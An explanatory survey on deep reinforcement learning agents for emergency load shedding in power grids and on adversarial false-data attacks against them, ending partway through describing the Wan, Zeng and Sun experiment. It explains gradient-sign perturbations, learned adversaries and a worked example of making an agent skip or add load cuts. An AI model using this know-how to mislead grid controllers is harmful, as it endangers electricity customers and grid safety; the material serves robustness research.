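# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning for emergency control and load shedding in power systems

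## Load shedding in a voltage emergency and the agents trained to do it

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Grid operators use it as a last resort in the seconds or minutes after a disturbance, when voltage or frequency is falling and milder measures would not work in time. It is one form of emergency control, the automatic or operator action that returns an unstable grid to a stable state after a fault. Relays with fixed settings do most of the automatic shedding today. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to shed load using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, improves by trial and error in a simulated grid. The agent's decisions depend only on the measurements it receives. Other researchers have since shown in simulation that small false changes to those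 measurements can make an agent shed the wrong amount of load.

### From a short circuit to a voltage emergency

Engineers represent a grid as a set of buses connected by lines. A bus is a node, typically a substation, where lines, generators and customers' loads meet. Voltages vary widely across a grid, so engineers usually state them per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value at that point. For example, 0.95 p.u. is 95% of nominal on both a 500-kilovolt line and a neighbourhood feeder.

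A fault is a short circuit, such as one caused by lightning striking a line or a tree falling on it. Current rushes into the fault, and voltage nearby drops sharply. Protection equipment then opens circuit breakers around the damaged section, which clears the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Voltage normally recovers almost at once, but sometimes it stays low for several seconds, which is called delayed voltage recovery.

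A US research initiative described by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory confirmed that stalled home air conditioners cause the delay in voltage recovery. The spinning parts of an air conditioner's compressor motor are so light that the energy they store could supply its rated power for only about a twentieth of a second. The motor therefore stops within tenths of a second when voltage dips. *Reactive Power and Load Transient* (Undrill, 2015) showed that the motor does not restart afterwards and draws five times its normal current while stalled. Much of that current carries reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields but does no net work, and a heavy reactive flow lowers the voltage at the far end of a line. *Commercial Building Motor Protection Response Report* (James and Kueck, 2015) describes a vicious circle in which low voltage stalls motors and the stalled motors keep the voltage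 low. It ends when thermal switches inside the air conditioners disconnect them from the grid.

On 5 August 1997 a fault hit Southern California Edison's 500-kilovolt network, and protection cleared it in two cycles, or a thirtieth of a second. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reports in its *Whitepaper on Transient Voltage Response Criteria* (2022) that 59 distribution circuits tripped, disconnecting about 3,500 megawatts of load. Voltage at one substation fell to roughly 0.75 p.u. and took 25 seconds to return to normal. System voltages then rose too high because so much load had been lost.

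The more serious risk is voltage collapse. Low voltage can trip nearby generators directly, or shut a plant down by stalling the motors that drive its pumps. Each lost generator removes some of the support that was holding voltage up. The Berkeley laboratory reports that delayed voltage recovery is common on local distribution systems but has generally not posed a significant threat to the bulk transmission system. NERC likewise writes that a slow recovery may carry little risk if nothing else trips as a result. Most events therefore interrupt supply to some customers, and emergency control exists mainly for the rare event that would spread.

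Planners judge whether a recovery is fast enough using a voltage recovery criterion, which states how far voltage must have recovered by given times after a fault is cleared. NERC requires every transmission planner to have one but prescribes no numbers, since the right ones depend on the system. Research on learned load shedding repeatedly uses a version from the planning criteria of the US utility Exelon, which requires voltage to return to at least 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 p.u. within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 p.u. within 1.5 seconds. Planners use such a rule to screen simulations for trouble, and NERC calls it a surrogate, "not necessarily a firm performance criterion". Researchers use it both to train controllers and to decide whether they pass. When a controller "fails the criterion" in these studies, the simulated grid has recovered too slowly, which is much less severe than a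 blackout.

### Relays with fixed settings

An under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) relay disconnects a set share of the load when voltage at its substation stays below a threshold for a set time, and it does so again if voltage remains low. Engineers choose these settings in advance from studies of a few typical or worst-case situations, and the settings then stay fixed. The relay acts quickly and needs no communication link, which makes it very useful in an emergency.

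When several substations register the same voltage dip, the relay at each one disconnects customers without coordinating with the others, even where cuts at one or two of the substations would have raised voltage at all of them. Relays can also act late, because they respond to voltage that is already low and cannot forecast where it is heading. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) makes this weakness central to its case for a learned controller.

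Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) applies the same kind of rule to frequency. When generation falls short of demand, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its nominal value, 60 hertz in North America. Justin and Paternain (2024), in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, use 59.5 hertz as the point where shedding has to start, before generators disconnect themselves. Conventional relays then drop fixed blocks of load whatever the size of the shortfall. If a grid is 320 megawatts short and its relays drop 300 at a time, the first block leaves a gap of 20 megawatts. If frequency keeps falling to the next threshold, the second block disconnects 280 megawatts more than needed. With smaller blocks, the early stages can shed too little to stop the decline when the shortfall is large.

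Engineers have also tried to improve load shedding without learning. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) defines adaptive under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) as shedding that adjusts to how far frequency has fallen, how fast it is falling, or both. For voltage, the main alternative is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the grid to search for the cuts that restore voltage at the lowest cost, applies them, and repeats the calculation at the next step. This coordinates the substations, but the search is slow and the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of the model. Human operators can't easily make these decisions either. They match the situation to the nearest entry in a table of prepared responses, and in the 2011 US Southwest blackout they had eleven minutes from start to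 finish, which was too little time to work out what was happening.

### The emergency as a learning problem

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a controller that coordinates substations as MPC does and still answers in time. Most of them worked at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They cast the emergency as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a decision that has to be taken again and again while the situation changes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function that scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step *t* the agent receives the state, picks an action and collects a reward *r*. Training pushes it to maximise the discounted sum of rewards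 from then on:

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

A cut that costs something now can therefore be the best choice if it averts larger penalties a second later.

A power grid's transition function consists of differential equations for the generators and motors and algebraic equations for the network that links them. The agent has no access to these equations and learns only from their effects on the measured parts of the grid's state. The measurements it receives are its observation, which may differ from the grid's true state.

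An agent cannot learn by trial and error on a live grid, so the team built an open-source simulator, Reinforcement Learning for Grid Control (RLGC). The learning algorithm is written in Python on top of the OpenAI Gym toolkit, and a Java program solves the grid equations. In each training run, the simulator applies a fault and gives the agent an observation, the agent returns an action, and the simulator computes how the grid responds until the next decision 0.1 seconds later. Between decisions it advances in steps of 0.002 seconds to keep the numerical solution stable. Earlier work on reinforcement learning for power systems had mostly used private simulators, so nobody could check one result against another. RLGC gave the field a common benchmark, which researchers studying attacks later used as well.

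The UVLS task runs on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard simulated transmission network with 39 buses and 10 generators. Huang and colleagues placed the load at buses 4, 7 and 18 behind step-down transformers and made half of it air-conditioner motors, so that voltage would recover slowly after a fault. The agent may shed load only at those three buses.

The agent's observation at any moment consists of eleven numbers. Eight are voltages, measured at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18 and on the low-voltage side of their transformers, and three are the fractions of load still connected at the controlled buses. A single snapshot cannot show whether voltage is rising or falling, so the agent receives the last ten snapshots, 110 numbers in all. At each of the three controlled buses it can do nothing or shed 20% of the initial load, which gives eight possible actions. The network that maps these inputs to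 the eight actions is small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

### What the reward pays for

Everything the agent learns about the purpose of load shedding comes from the reward. At an ordinary step it has three terms:

r(t) = 260 · (sum of voltage shortfalls) − 150 · (load shed, in p.u.) − 3 · (invalid actions)

A voltage shortfall is the distance by which a bus lies below the line that the recovery criterion draws at that moment, written as a negative number, and zero for any bus at or above the line. The line rises in steps:

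| Time since the fault cleared | Voltage required |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.33 s | 0.70 p.u. |
| 0.33 to 0.5 s | 0.80 p.u. |
| 0.5 to 1.5 s | 0.90 p.u. |
| after 1.5 s | 0.95 p.u. |

Suppose one bus is at 0.85 p.u. one second after the fault clears. That is 0.05 p.u. below the required voltage, so the agent loses 13 points at that step, and there are ten steps per second. If the bus is still at 0.85 p.u. a second later, the required voltage has risen and the loss doubles to 26 points per step. The load term instead discourages shedding, because it penalizes the agent for each customer it disconnects. The third term is a small penalty for ordering load shedding at a bus that has no load left.

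If any bus is still below 0.95 p.u. more than four seconds after the fault clears, the reward is −1,000 regardless of the other terms. This penalty makes failed recovery by far the worst outcome, and it is why the agent learns to shed load at all, even though shedding also lowers its reward.

Huang and colleagues set the three weights by hand. They ran random actions through the simulator to find a sensible range, then trained agents with several combinations and kept the one that performed best. Zhang and colleagues considered this tuning a defect and designed a reward without weights, in which any step that meets the criterion scores higher than any step that violates it. The 2019 reward also gives no credit for voltage above the required level, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a margin. This is a reasonable way to limit load shedding when the measurements are accurate.

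### Three learning algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained their agent as a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates the total discounted reward that would follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. It uses randomly sampled past steps to keep learning stable. The method suits a small set of actions, such as the eight here.

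Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, raising them for actions that turned out better than expected. It limits how much one update can change these probabilities, so a single unlucky batch of simulations does not undo what the agent has learned.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains two kinds of network together, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. It rewards randomness in the actor's choices, which keeps the agent exploring, and it can learn from old experience as well as new.

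### How the agent compared with relays and MPC

Training took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours on one workstation. The training faults occurred at bus 4, 15 or 21 and lasted 0.05 or 0.08 seconds, and some runs had no fault. For testing, Huang and colleagues combined four load levels, thirty fault locations, four fault durations and two sets of air-conditioner parameters into 960 scenarios. In 462 of these, voltage would have recovered too slowly without load shedding, and the comparison uses those 462.

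The agent earned a higher reward than the UVLS relays in 92.22% of the 462 scenarios. How it compared with MPC depended on how well the model matched the grid. The agent did better in only 57.22% of the 229 scenarios where the air conditioners behaved as they had in training. In the other 233, the researchers raised by 10% two parameters that govern when motors stall, to imitate the error in any real grid model. Neither controller had been prepared for this change, but it reduced MPC's performance more, and the agent did better in 90.56% of these scenarios. The agent's average computing time was 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.73 for MPC. Speed may be the agent's greatest advantage, because MPC takes too long for an emergency that is decided within a few seconds.

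In one scenario, load was at 120% of normal, a fault struck bus 3 for 0.1 seconds, the motor parameters were 10% off, and the researchers added slight random noise to the agent's observations. Under relay control, voltages at the three load buses had still not recovered three seconds after the fault cleared, so the relays kept shedding load. The agent quickly raised voltages above the required level while shedding nothing at bus 4, where the relays shed 120 megawatts, and about 15 megawatts less than the relays at bus 18. MPC restored voltages to slightly higher levels than the agent did, but it shed 26 megawatts more than the agent at bus 7 and about 15 more at bus 18.

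These results are good, but the comparison favours the agent because it uses the reward that the agent was trained to maximise and the relays were not designed for. The win rate also doesn't measure how large the wins were, and in about 36 scenarios the relays did at least as well as the agent.

Zhang and colleagues used a measure that is easier to read, the share of 2,000 simulated emergencies in which voltage met the recovery criterion. On a 12-bus system their DQN agent met it in 98.40% of cases and the relay in 0.75%, and on a 68-bus system the agent met it in 89.15% and the relay in none. The agent also kept more of the controllable load connected, with 88.54% remaining against 81.22% under the relay on the smaller system, and 93.82% against 85.55% on the larger one. In this set-up the relay sheds load once voltage has dropped below the criterion, so on a strict reading it has already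 failed the test by the time it acts. The load figures are therefore the fairer comparison, and they still favour the agent by seven or eight percentage points.

### Larger grids, several agents and frequency

Later work has kept the basic formulation and extended it. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again takes bus voltages and remaining load as the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) uses the 39-bus system again, with a training method that treats the recovery criterion as a safety requirement. In *Physics-Informed Evolutionary Strategy Based Control for Mitigating Delayed Voltage Recovery*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a larger, 300-bus system. They trained the controller to adapt to unfamiliar operating conditions and added a learned filter that removes unnecessary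 load cuts from the controller's options.

A single agent scales poorly because each additional bus with an on-off choice doubles the number of possible actions. In *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Deep Reinforcement Learning for Post-Contingency Grid Emergency Voltage Control*, Zhang and Yue (2024) divided the 68-bus system into six areas and gave each its own SAC agent. The agents share information during training through a mechanism that weights the other areas' contributions, but once trained, each acts only on its own area's voltages. In 1,000 simulated faults, this design did better overall than multi-agent versions of DQN and plain SAC, and the DQN version repeatedly let voltage fall below the criterion. Zhang and Yue did not compare their design with relays. By this point, researchers were mostly comparing learned controllers with one another, which gives little evidence of the gain over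 equipment already in service.

Frequency has drawn more attention as wind, solar and batteries replace conventional generators, whose heavy rotors slow any change in frequency. Justin and Paternain trained a SAC agent for UFLS on the 68-bus system. It sheds 5% of the load at any of seven large buses, for up to four rounds, until a second neural network predicts that frequency would stay within limits after each of a list of faults. Using that network in place of a full simulation cut training from 125 hours to under one hour. When the reward counted only the load shed, the agent made 55.5% of unsafe cases safe, as checked by full simulation. Adding a large bonus for safety raised the figure to 92.2% but roughly doubled the amount of load shed.

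The newest studies combine these strands, and much of the work still uses the 39-bus system. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Adaptive Load Shedding Using Dual DDQN*, put two agents at each load bus, one to choose how much load to shed and one to choose how long to wait. Both use double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) uses PPO to adjust generators as well as shed load. In its simulations, frequency never fell below 59.58 hertz and settled at 59.91 within 40 seconds, while voltage after the fault stayed within 0.067 p.u. of its target. None of this is operating experience, and *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms as "virtually non-existent".

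## How a false measurement leads to shedding too little, too late or too much

If an attacker alters the measurements on their way to a load-shedding agent, the agent picks an action that suits a different situation from the one the grid is in. The alteration itself does not change the real voltages, so the damage comes only when the grid responds to that action.

### What the attacker can change

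*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) sets out a threat model for learned grid controllers in general, stating what an attacker knows and can do. The attacker can add false data to the agent's inputs but cannot change a real voltage, cut off a line, edit the agent's parameters or interfere with its training. The grid itself still evolves from its true state. Chen and colleagues consider this model realistic because operators guard their control algorithms closely, while sensing and communication networks have known weaknesses.

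*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) applies the same idea to UVLS. It studies white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the agent's parameters, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the false data on one agent and uses it against another. As in a transfer attack, the attacker in Chen and colleagues' model doesn't need the target agent's parameters, but must be able to feed that agent trial inputs and watch what it does. That seems a lot to assume for an emergency controller inside a utility's own systems.

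All these models limit the size of the false change to ε (epsilon). Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker who could report any voltage could make any controller, including a fixed relay, do anything. The limit can represent the largest change that would go unnoticed or the ordinary error of the instruments. In the second case, the same mathematics describes worst-case measurement noise, even without an attacker.

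### Choosing the worst false reading

Let *s* be the true recent measurements, *s′* the false version, and π(*s′*) the action the agent takes when it receives *s′*. At each step the attacker's problem is:

minimise R(s, π(s′)) over s′, subject to ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε

Here R is the agent's reward and ‖s′ − s‖ is the distance between the false and true measurements. If distance means the largest change to any single measurement, ε = 0.01 lets the attacker change every voltage by up to 0.01 p.u. Other definitions limit the total change or the number of altered measurements. The reward depends on the true state, because motors respond to the real voltage, so the false data affect it only through the agent's choice of action.

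Minimising the agent's reward one step at a time can backfire on the attacker. Huang and colleagues' reward function subtracts 150 points for each 1 p.u. of load shed (100 megawatts on the usual base) in the step when the cut happens. If the cut raises eight voltages by 0.01 p.u. each, the agent regains only about 21 points in that step. An attacker who considered only that step would therefore often push the agent to shed, which might rescue the grid. The penalties for not shedding come later. If one bus stays at 0.85 p.u. from half a second to four seconds after the fault clears, the agent loses 780 points over 35 steps, and the 1,000-point penalty for failed recovery comes after that.

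The attacker has to account for future rewards, or else choose a bad action in advance and steer the agent towards it. Wan and colleagues did the latter, steering their agents towards shedding nothing. Chen and colleagues formulated two problems. In the first, the attacker pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice at a single step. In the second, the attacker chooses a sequence of false measurements that drives the grid towards a target state. Solving the second problem in full requires a model of how the grid responds, which an outsider may not have. Chen and colleagues tested only a single-step version of it.

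### A worked example

The agent in this example is invented and far simpler than a neural network. It looks at one bus, and at each step it computes a score from the present voltage and the previous one:

score = 10 · (0.90 − V_now) − 20 · (V_now − V_prev)

The agent sheds load when the score is positive. The score's first term grows as voltage falls below 0.90 p.u., and its second term lowers the score when voltage is rising, because a grid that is already recovering may not need to shed load.

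Suppose the true voltage was 0.855 p.u. at the previous step and is 0.860 now. The first term is 0.40 and the second subtracts 0.10, so the score is 0.30 and the agent sheds load. If an attacker lowers the previous reading and raises the present one by 0.007 each, the agent receives 0.848 and 0.867, which look like a fast recovery. The score falls to −0.05 and the agent sheds no load.

To fool an under-voltage relay set at 0.90 p.u., the attacker would have to add about 0.04 p.u., nearly six times as much as to fool the agent, because the relay compares only the present voltage with its threshold. The agent is more sensitive because it multiplies the difference between two almost equal numbers by 20. Using the trend lets a learned controller act before a relay would, but it also magnifies small errors.

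The direction of each error matters as much as its size. There are four ways to combine errors of 0.007 p.u. in the two readings:

| Error in V_now | Error in V_prev | Score | Agent's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.05 | no shedding |
| +0.007 | +0.007 | 0.23 | sheds |
| −0.007 | −0.007 | 0.37 | sheds |
| −0.007 | +0.007 | 0.65 | sheds |

Only one of the four combinations of signs changes the decision, so if the signs were random, the agent would still act correctly three times out of four. An engineer who tested it with random noise might conclude that it was fairly robust.

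The same rule can make the agent shed load needlessly. If the true voltages are 0.925 and then 0.930 p.u., the score is −0.40 and the agent correctly sheds nothing. Raising the first reading and lowering the second by 0.009 p.u. each makes the voltage appear to fall from 0.934 to 0.921 p.u. The score rises to 0.05, and the agent disconnects customers while the grid is recovering.

### Why gradients make small changes effective

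An attacker finds the harmful combination from the gradient, the list of slopes showing how much the score changes for a small change in each input. In the example, the slope is −30 for the present voltage and +20 for the previous one. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker raises the present reading by ε and lowers the previous one by ε. This lowers the score by 50ε, so any ε above 0.006 pushes a score of 0.30 below zero.

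An attacker can move an agent's score further when the agent takes more inputs. Huang and colleagues' agent takes 110 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that its score is equally sensitive to each of them. Altering all 110 by the same amount, with every sign chosen to push the score in the same direction, would move it 110 times as far as altering one. If the signs were random, the errors would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move about 10.5 times as far (the square root of 110). An attack would therefore move the score about ten times as far as random errors of the same size, without making any single measurement look unusual.

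Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, give the simplest form of this calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

false change = ε · sign(gradient of J)

J is the function the attacker wants to increase, such as the gap between the agent's normal action and its worst one. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the result back within the limit. Chung and Zhang use both attacks against a controller that regulates voltage on local distribution networks, which is a different task from load shedding.

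The exact slopes matter little in this method as long as their signs are right, so Chen and colleagues can attack without the agent's parameters. They nudge each input up and then down and take the sign of the difference between the results. For an agent with 110 inputs, each estimate of the gradient takes 220 queries.

### How errors build up in a closed loop

Most demonstrations of this weakness began with image classifiers, where a false input produces only one wrong label. A load-shedding agent works in a closed loop, so each action changes the grid from which the next decision starts. In the RLGC benchmark, the agent decides every 0.1 seconds, so suppressing one decision delays a cut by that long. Even in that time, voltage may sag and more motors may stall, and a cut that would have been large enough may become too small.

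Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation its standard mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It takes an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a set B(*s*), which contains every false state that the attacker may present when the true state is *s*. For a fixed agent, the lowest total reward the attacker can force from state *s* onwards satisfies:

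V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s′) · Σₓ p(x|s,a) · [R(s,a,x) + γ·V(x)]

The agent chooses action *a* with a probability that depends on the false state *s′*. The grid moves to a new state *x* with a probability that depends on the true state *s*. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted worst case from *x* onwards, and the attacker picks the *s′* that makes the whole sum smallest. The term γ·V(*x*) accounts for harm that builds up over time, so the attacker will accept a small gain for the agent now, such as an avoided load cut, if this leads to a much worse state later.

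Zhang and colleagues proved that this equation has a single solution, so every fixed agent has a definite worst case. They also showed that a policy that is optimal without an attacker can fail under attack. In a three-state example, such a policy received no reward once an attacker swapped the states it observed, while a random policy was unaffected and still received some reward. In some problems, no policy is best in every state under attack, so a designer has to give up performance in some states to gain it in others.

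They also derived a limit on the damage. The most reward an agent can lose is at most a constant α times the largest shift in its action probabilities that any allowed false state can cause, where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · (largest possible reward or penalty at one step)

If no allowed change can alter the agent's behaviour, the loss is zero. Otherwise the bound is of little practical use for load shedding. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest one-step penalty, but an agent whose rewards are never positive, as in the UVLS task, can lose at most 100 times that penalty in total. The bound is therefore informative only when false data shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point, whereas a single flipped decision by a DQN agent shifts them by 100 percentage points.

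The formula doesn't show how much damage an attack can do, so researchers have to search for strong attacks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) find them by training the attacker. When the agent is fixed, the agent and its environment form a Markov decision process for the attacker, in which the actions are false observations and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn the attack without access to the agent's gradients.

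In one demonstration, an agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a target while avoiding traps. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one square. Without interference the agent always reaches the target, but the trained attacker repeatedly makes it walk into a trap. The agent looks up the best move for each square instead of using a neural network, so a smoother or more accurate network would not have helped. In simulated walking robots, an earlier attack made the robot stop, while the learned attack made it move backwards.

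An attacker can deceive a load-shedding agent for longer if they can change past readings as well as new ones. Wan and colleagues let the attacker alter the agent's whole input, including stored measurements from earlier steps. In the worked example, such an attacker can recreate the harmful pattern at every step with changes of 0.007 p.u. If the attacker can falsify each reading only once, as it arrives, the reading that was 0.007 p.u. too high becomes the previous reading at the next step, where it adds 0.14 to the score and encourages shedding. If the true score stayed at 0.30, this attacker would need a constant offset above 0.03 p.u. to prevent shedding indefinitely, which is not far below the 0.04 p.u. needed to fool the relay. Much of the agent's extra vulnerability in the example therefore comes from the attacker's ability to change stored readings.

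### Too little load shed

When an agent sheds too little load after a fault, motors stall when they might have recovered, and voltage stays low. Many transmission lines have relays that estimate the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current. Low voltage and heavy current reduce that ratio, so a relay may falsely detect a nearby fault and disconnect a healthy line. NERC lists this as one way low voltage leads to cascading failures. It also warns that sustained voltage below 0.87 p.u. at a generator's terminals could damage the machine, and that the converters on high-voltage direct-current links can fail when voltage is low. Enough of these losses can cause voltage collapse.

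However, a false measurement cannot make the original fault worse. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that most delayed recoveries stay local. An attack during an ordinary fault would therefore probably only slow the recovery, though during a rare severe fault it could remove the last defence.

### Load shed too late

In *Distributed Undervoltage Load Shedding*, Otomega, Glavic and Van Cutsem describe the time, location and amount of shedding as closely related. Until some critical moment, shedding the same amount of load will save the grid regardless of when it is shed. After that moment, more load must be shed, and eventually no amount is enough. In slow emergencies, a short wait can reduce the amount needed because other equipment has time to raise the voltage.

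Load shedding must act quickly when many of the loads are motors. Otomega and Van Cutsem (2011), in *A load shedding scheme against both short- and long-term voltage instabilities*, simulated a 20-generator network in which motors made up half the load in the threatened area. Controllers that waited three seconds after voltage crossed their threshold could not stop it from reaching very low values, whether they disconnected motors, other loads or both. With delays between 0.2 and 1 second, the controllers saved the system over a wide range of settings, and the best delay was 0.3 seconds. These controllers were rule-based, but the motors would respond in the same way to a learning agent. For an agent that makes ten decisions per second, a three-second delay means 30 suppressed decisions in a row.

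The first moments after a fault matter most because motors are slowing down but have not all stopped. *Distributed load interruption and shedding against voltage delayed recovery or instability* (Otomega and Van Cutsem, 2013) proposes a fast, temporary cut to some loads then, which helps the motors regain speed. If a false measurement delays the cut, it can come too late to help them, even if the agent later sheds all the load it is allowed to.

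### Too much load shed

Excessive shedding disconnects customers unnecessarily and causes high voltage. With less load, the lines carry less current and lose less voltage. Capacitors installed to support voltage under heavy load stay connected and raise it further. In Otomega and Van Cutsem's 2011 simulations of a fast collapse, voltage rose to a clearly unacceptable level after the controllers cut a large amount of load at once while capacitors remained connected at four of the five load buses. Disconnecting capacitors together with the load mitigated the problem. Otomega and Van Cutsem counted transmission voltage below 0.7 p.u. as failure and above 1.1 p.u. as overvoltage, which they considered undesirable but preferable to failure.

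High voltage can also cause problems later. NERC describes capacitor banks that switch off when voltage is too high and then stay locked out, leaving them unavailable to support voltage when the air conditioners start again. The reward in the UVLS benchmark has no penalty for high voltage, so an experiment that measures harm by lost reward will count the disconnected load but not the harm from high voltage.

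Over-shedding also disturbs frequency. Justin and Paternain describe each generator with the swing equation:

2H · df/dt = ΔP − D · Δf

Here *f* is frequency, Δ*f* is its deviation from nominal, Δ*P* is the power going into the generator minus the power the grid draws from it, *H* is the inertia of the generator's rotating parts and *D* is damping. Shedding too little load leaves Δ*P* negative, so frequency keeps falling, while shedding too much makes Δ*P* positive, so frequency rises. Justin and Paternain require frequency to stay between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, and they set the upper limit to prevent over-shedding.

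The equation also shows how quickly frequency falls while load shedding is delayed. Suppose generation suddenly falls 10% short on a 60-hertz system with an inertia constant of 5 seconds. Ignoring damping and any response from the power plants, frequency drops at 0.6 hertz per second and reaches 59.5 hertz after about 0.83 seconds. With half the inertia, it takes 0.42 seconds. A grid with more wind and solar has less inertia, so the same false measurement leaves less time to correct the mistake.

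### How electrical laws limit false data

An attacker cannot choose the false numbers freely and expect them to be believable, because the true ones obey physical laws. Chung and Zhang write the law for real power at bus *i* as:

generation − load = |Uᵢ| · Σⱼ |Uⱼ| · (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

|U| is the size of the voltage at each bus, θᵢⱼ is the difference in timing between the voltage waves at buses *i* and *j*, and G and B describe the lines between them. A companion equation covers reactive power. Together they tie the voltage at one bus to the voltages at its neighbours and to the power that flows between them. If an attacker raises one reported voltage by 0.05 p.u. and leaves everything else alone, the reported values no longer satisfy the equations. Software that compares many measurements can detect the mismatch.

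Wan and colleagues point out that bus voltages are "mutually restrained", which makes them harder to alter unnoticed. Image pixels are not linked by equations in this way, so an attacker can change one without contradicting the next. Some of the RLGC agent's inputs can also be cross-checked. Its voltages include readings from both sides of the same transformers, and the fractions of load still connected largely follow from the agent's earlier orders.

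These checks have to allow small mismatches because instruments are never exact, so false changes within that tolerance will pass. The agent's eleven measurements cover only a small part of the 39-bus network, so a thorough check needs data from elsewhere. To stop a bad decision, the check must also finish within the 0.1 seconds between decisions.

It is still unclear how much the attacks on load shedding would weaken if the false data had to be physically consistent. Wan and colleagues kept their false data within basic limits on voltage and load but left fuller physical constraints to future work, so some of their combinations of false measurements may be impossible on a real grid. In *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (2023), Zeng, Sun and colleagues studied a different grid-control task and found that false data can respect nonlinear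 physical constraints and still mislead learned controllers.

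## The main attack experiment, on the IEEE 39-bus system

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* describes what appears to be the only detailed attack experiment on learned load shedding. Wan, Zeng and Sun presented it in 2022 at IJCAI, a major AI conference. They fed limited amounts of false data to three trained agents in simulation. When they steered one agent towards shedding nothing, voltage was below the recovery criterion 27% to 39% of the time, depending on the attack method, compared with 0.7% without an attack. When they only pushed that agent away from its usual decisions, its reward fell sharply, but voltage recovered almost as well as without an attack.

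### Three agents on a small grid

Wan and colleagues used the RLGC simulator and the same form of reward as Huang and colleagues. Their description of the experiments shows that they used the 39-bus system, although their abstract mentions "the standard IEEE reliability test system", which is a different benchmark.

At each step an agent receives seven new measurements, which are the voltages at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18 and the fractions of load still connected at buses 4, 7 and 18. It also receives the same measurements from recent steps. Huang and colleagues' agent received eleven new measurements per step because it also received voltages from the low-voltage side of the transformers. If Wan and colleagues left those out, their attacker had fewer related readings to keep consistent with one another.

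All three agents can shed load only at buses 4, 7 and 18. At each decision, the DQN agent either does nothing at a bus or sheds 20% of its initial load, while the SAC and PPO agents can choose any cut from zero to 50%. If that range also refers to the initial load, the SAC agent can shed all the load at a bus in two decisions, or 0.2 seconds, while the DQN agent needs five. In that case, an attacker could cause needless load shedding faster through the SAC agent.

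The attacks began after training, so the false data could not affect what the agents learned. The attacker could alter an agent's input at every step, but may not need that much access. Wan and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Lin and colleagues disturbed other learned agents at only a quarter of the time steps and did as much harm as a simpler attack. Wan and colleagues do not report how many load-shedding decisions an attacker has to corrupt. The number could be small, since the first second or so after a fault matters most.

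The researchers ran the attacks with and without two defences of their own design. The results without the defences show how vulnerable the controller itself is.

### Steering an agent towards shedding nothing

An ideal attacker would work out, at every step, which action would harm the grid most, and then find false measurements that make the agent choose it. Finding the worst action is a hard problem in itself, and Wan and colleagues skip it. They assume that in a voltage emergency the worst thing an agent can do is shed nothing, and they call an attack with this aim recovery-targeted. The attacker's problem at each step is then roughly:

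minimise ‖π(s′) − a₀‖ over s′, subject to ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε

Here *a₀* is the action of shedding no load at any bus. As before, *s* is the true input, *s′* is the false one and π(*s′*) is the agent's response to it. Suppose the agent would normally cut 30% at bus 4 and 10% at bus 7. The distance between its action and *a₀* is the sum of these cuts, 0.4, and the attacker looks for false readings that bring this distance close to zero.

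This goal needs no model of how the grid responds, and it avoids the mistake of minimising the reward one step at a time. But shedding no load is often correct. In 498 of Huang and colleagues' 960 test scenarios, voltage recovered well enough without any shedding, so a recovery-targeted attack would do no harm there.

For comparison, Wan and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, which push an agent away from its normal action in whatever direction is easiest. They tested five attack methods, each in an untargeted and a recovery-targeted version.

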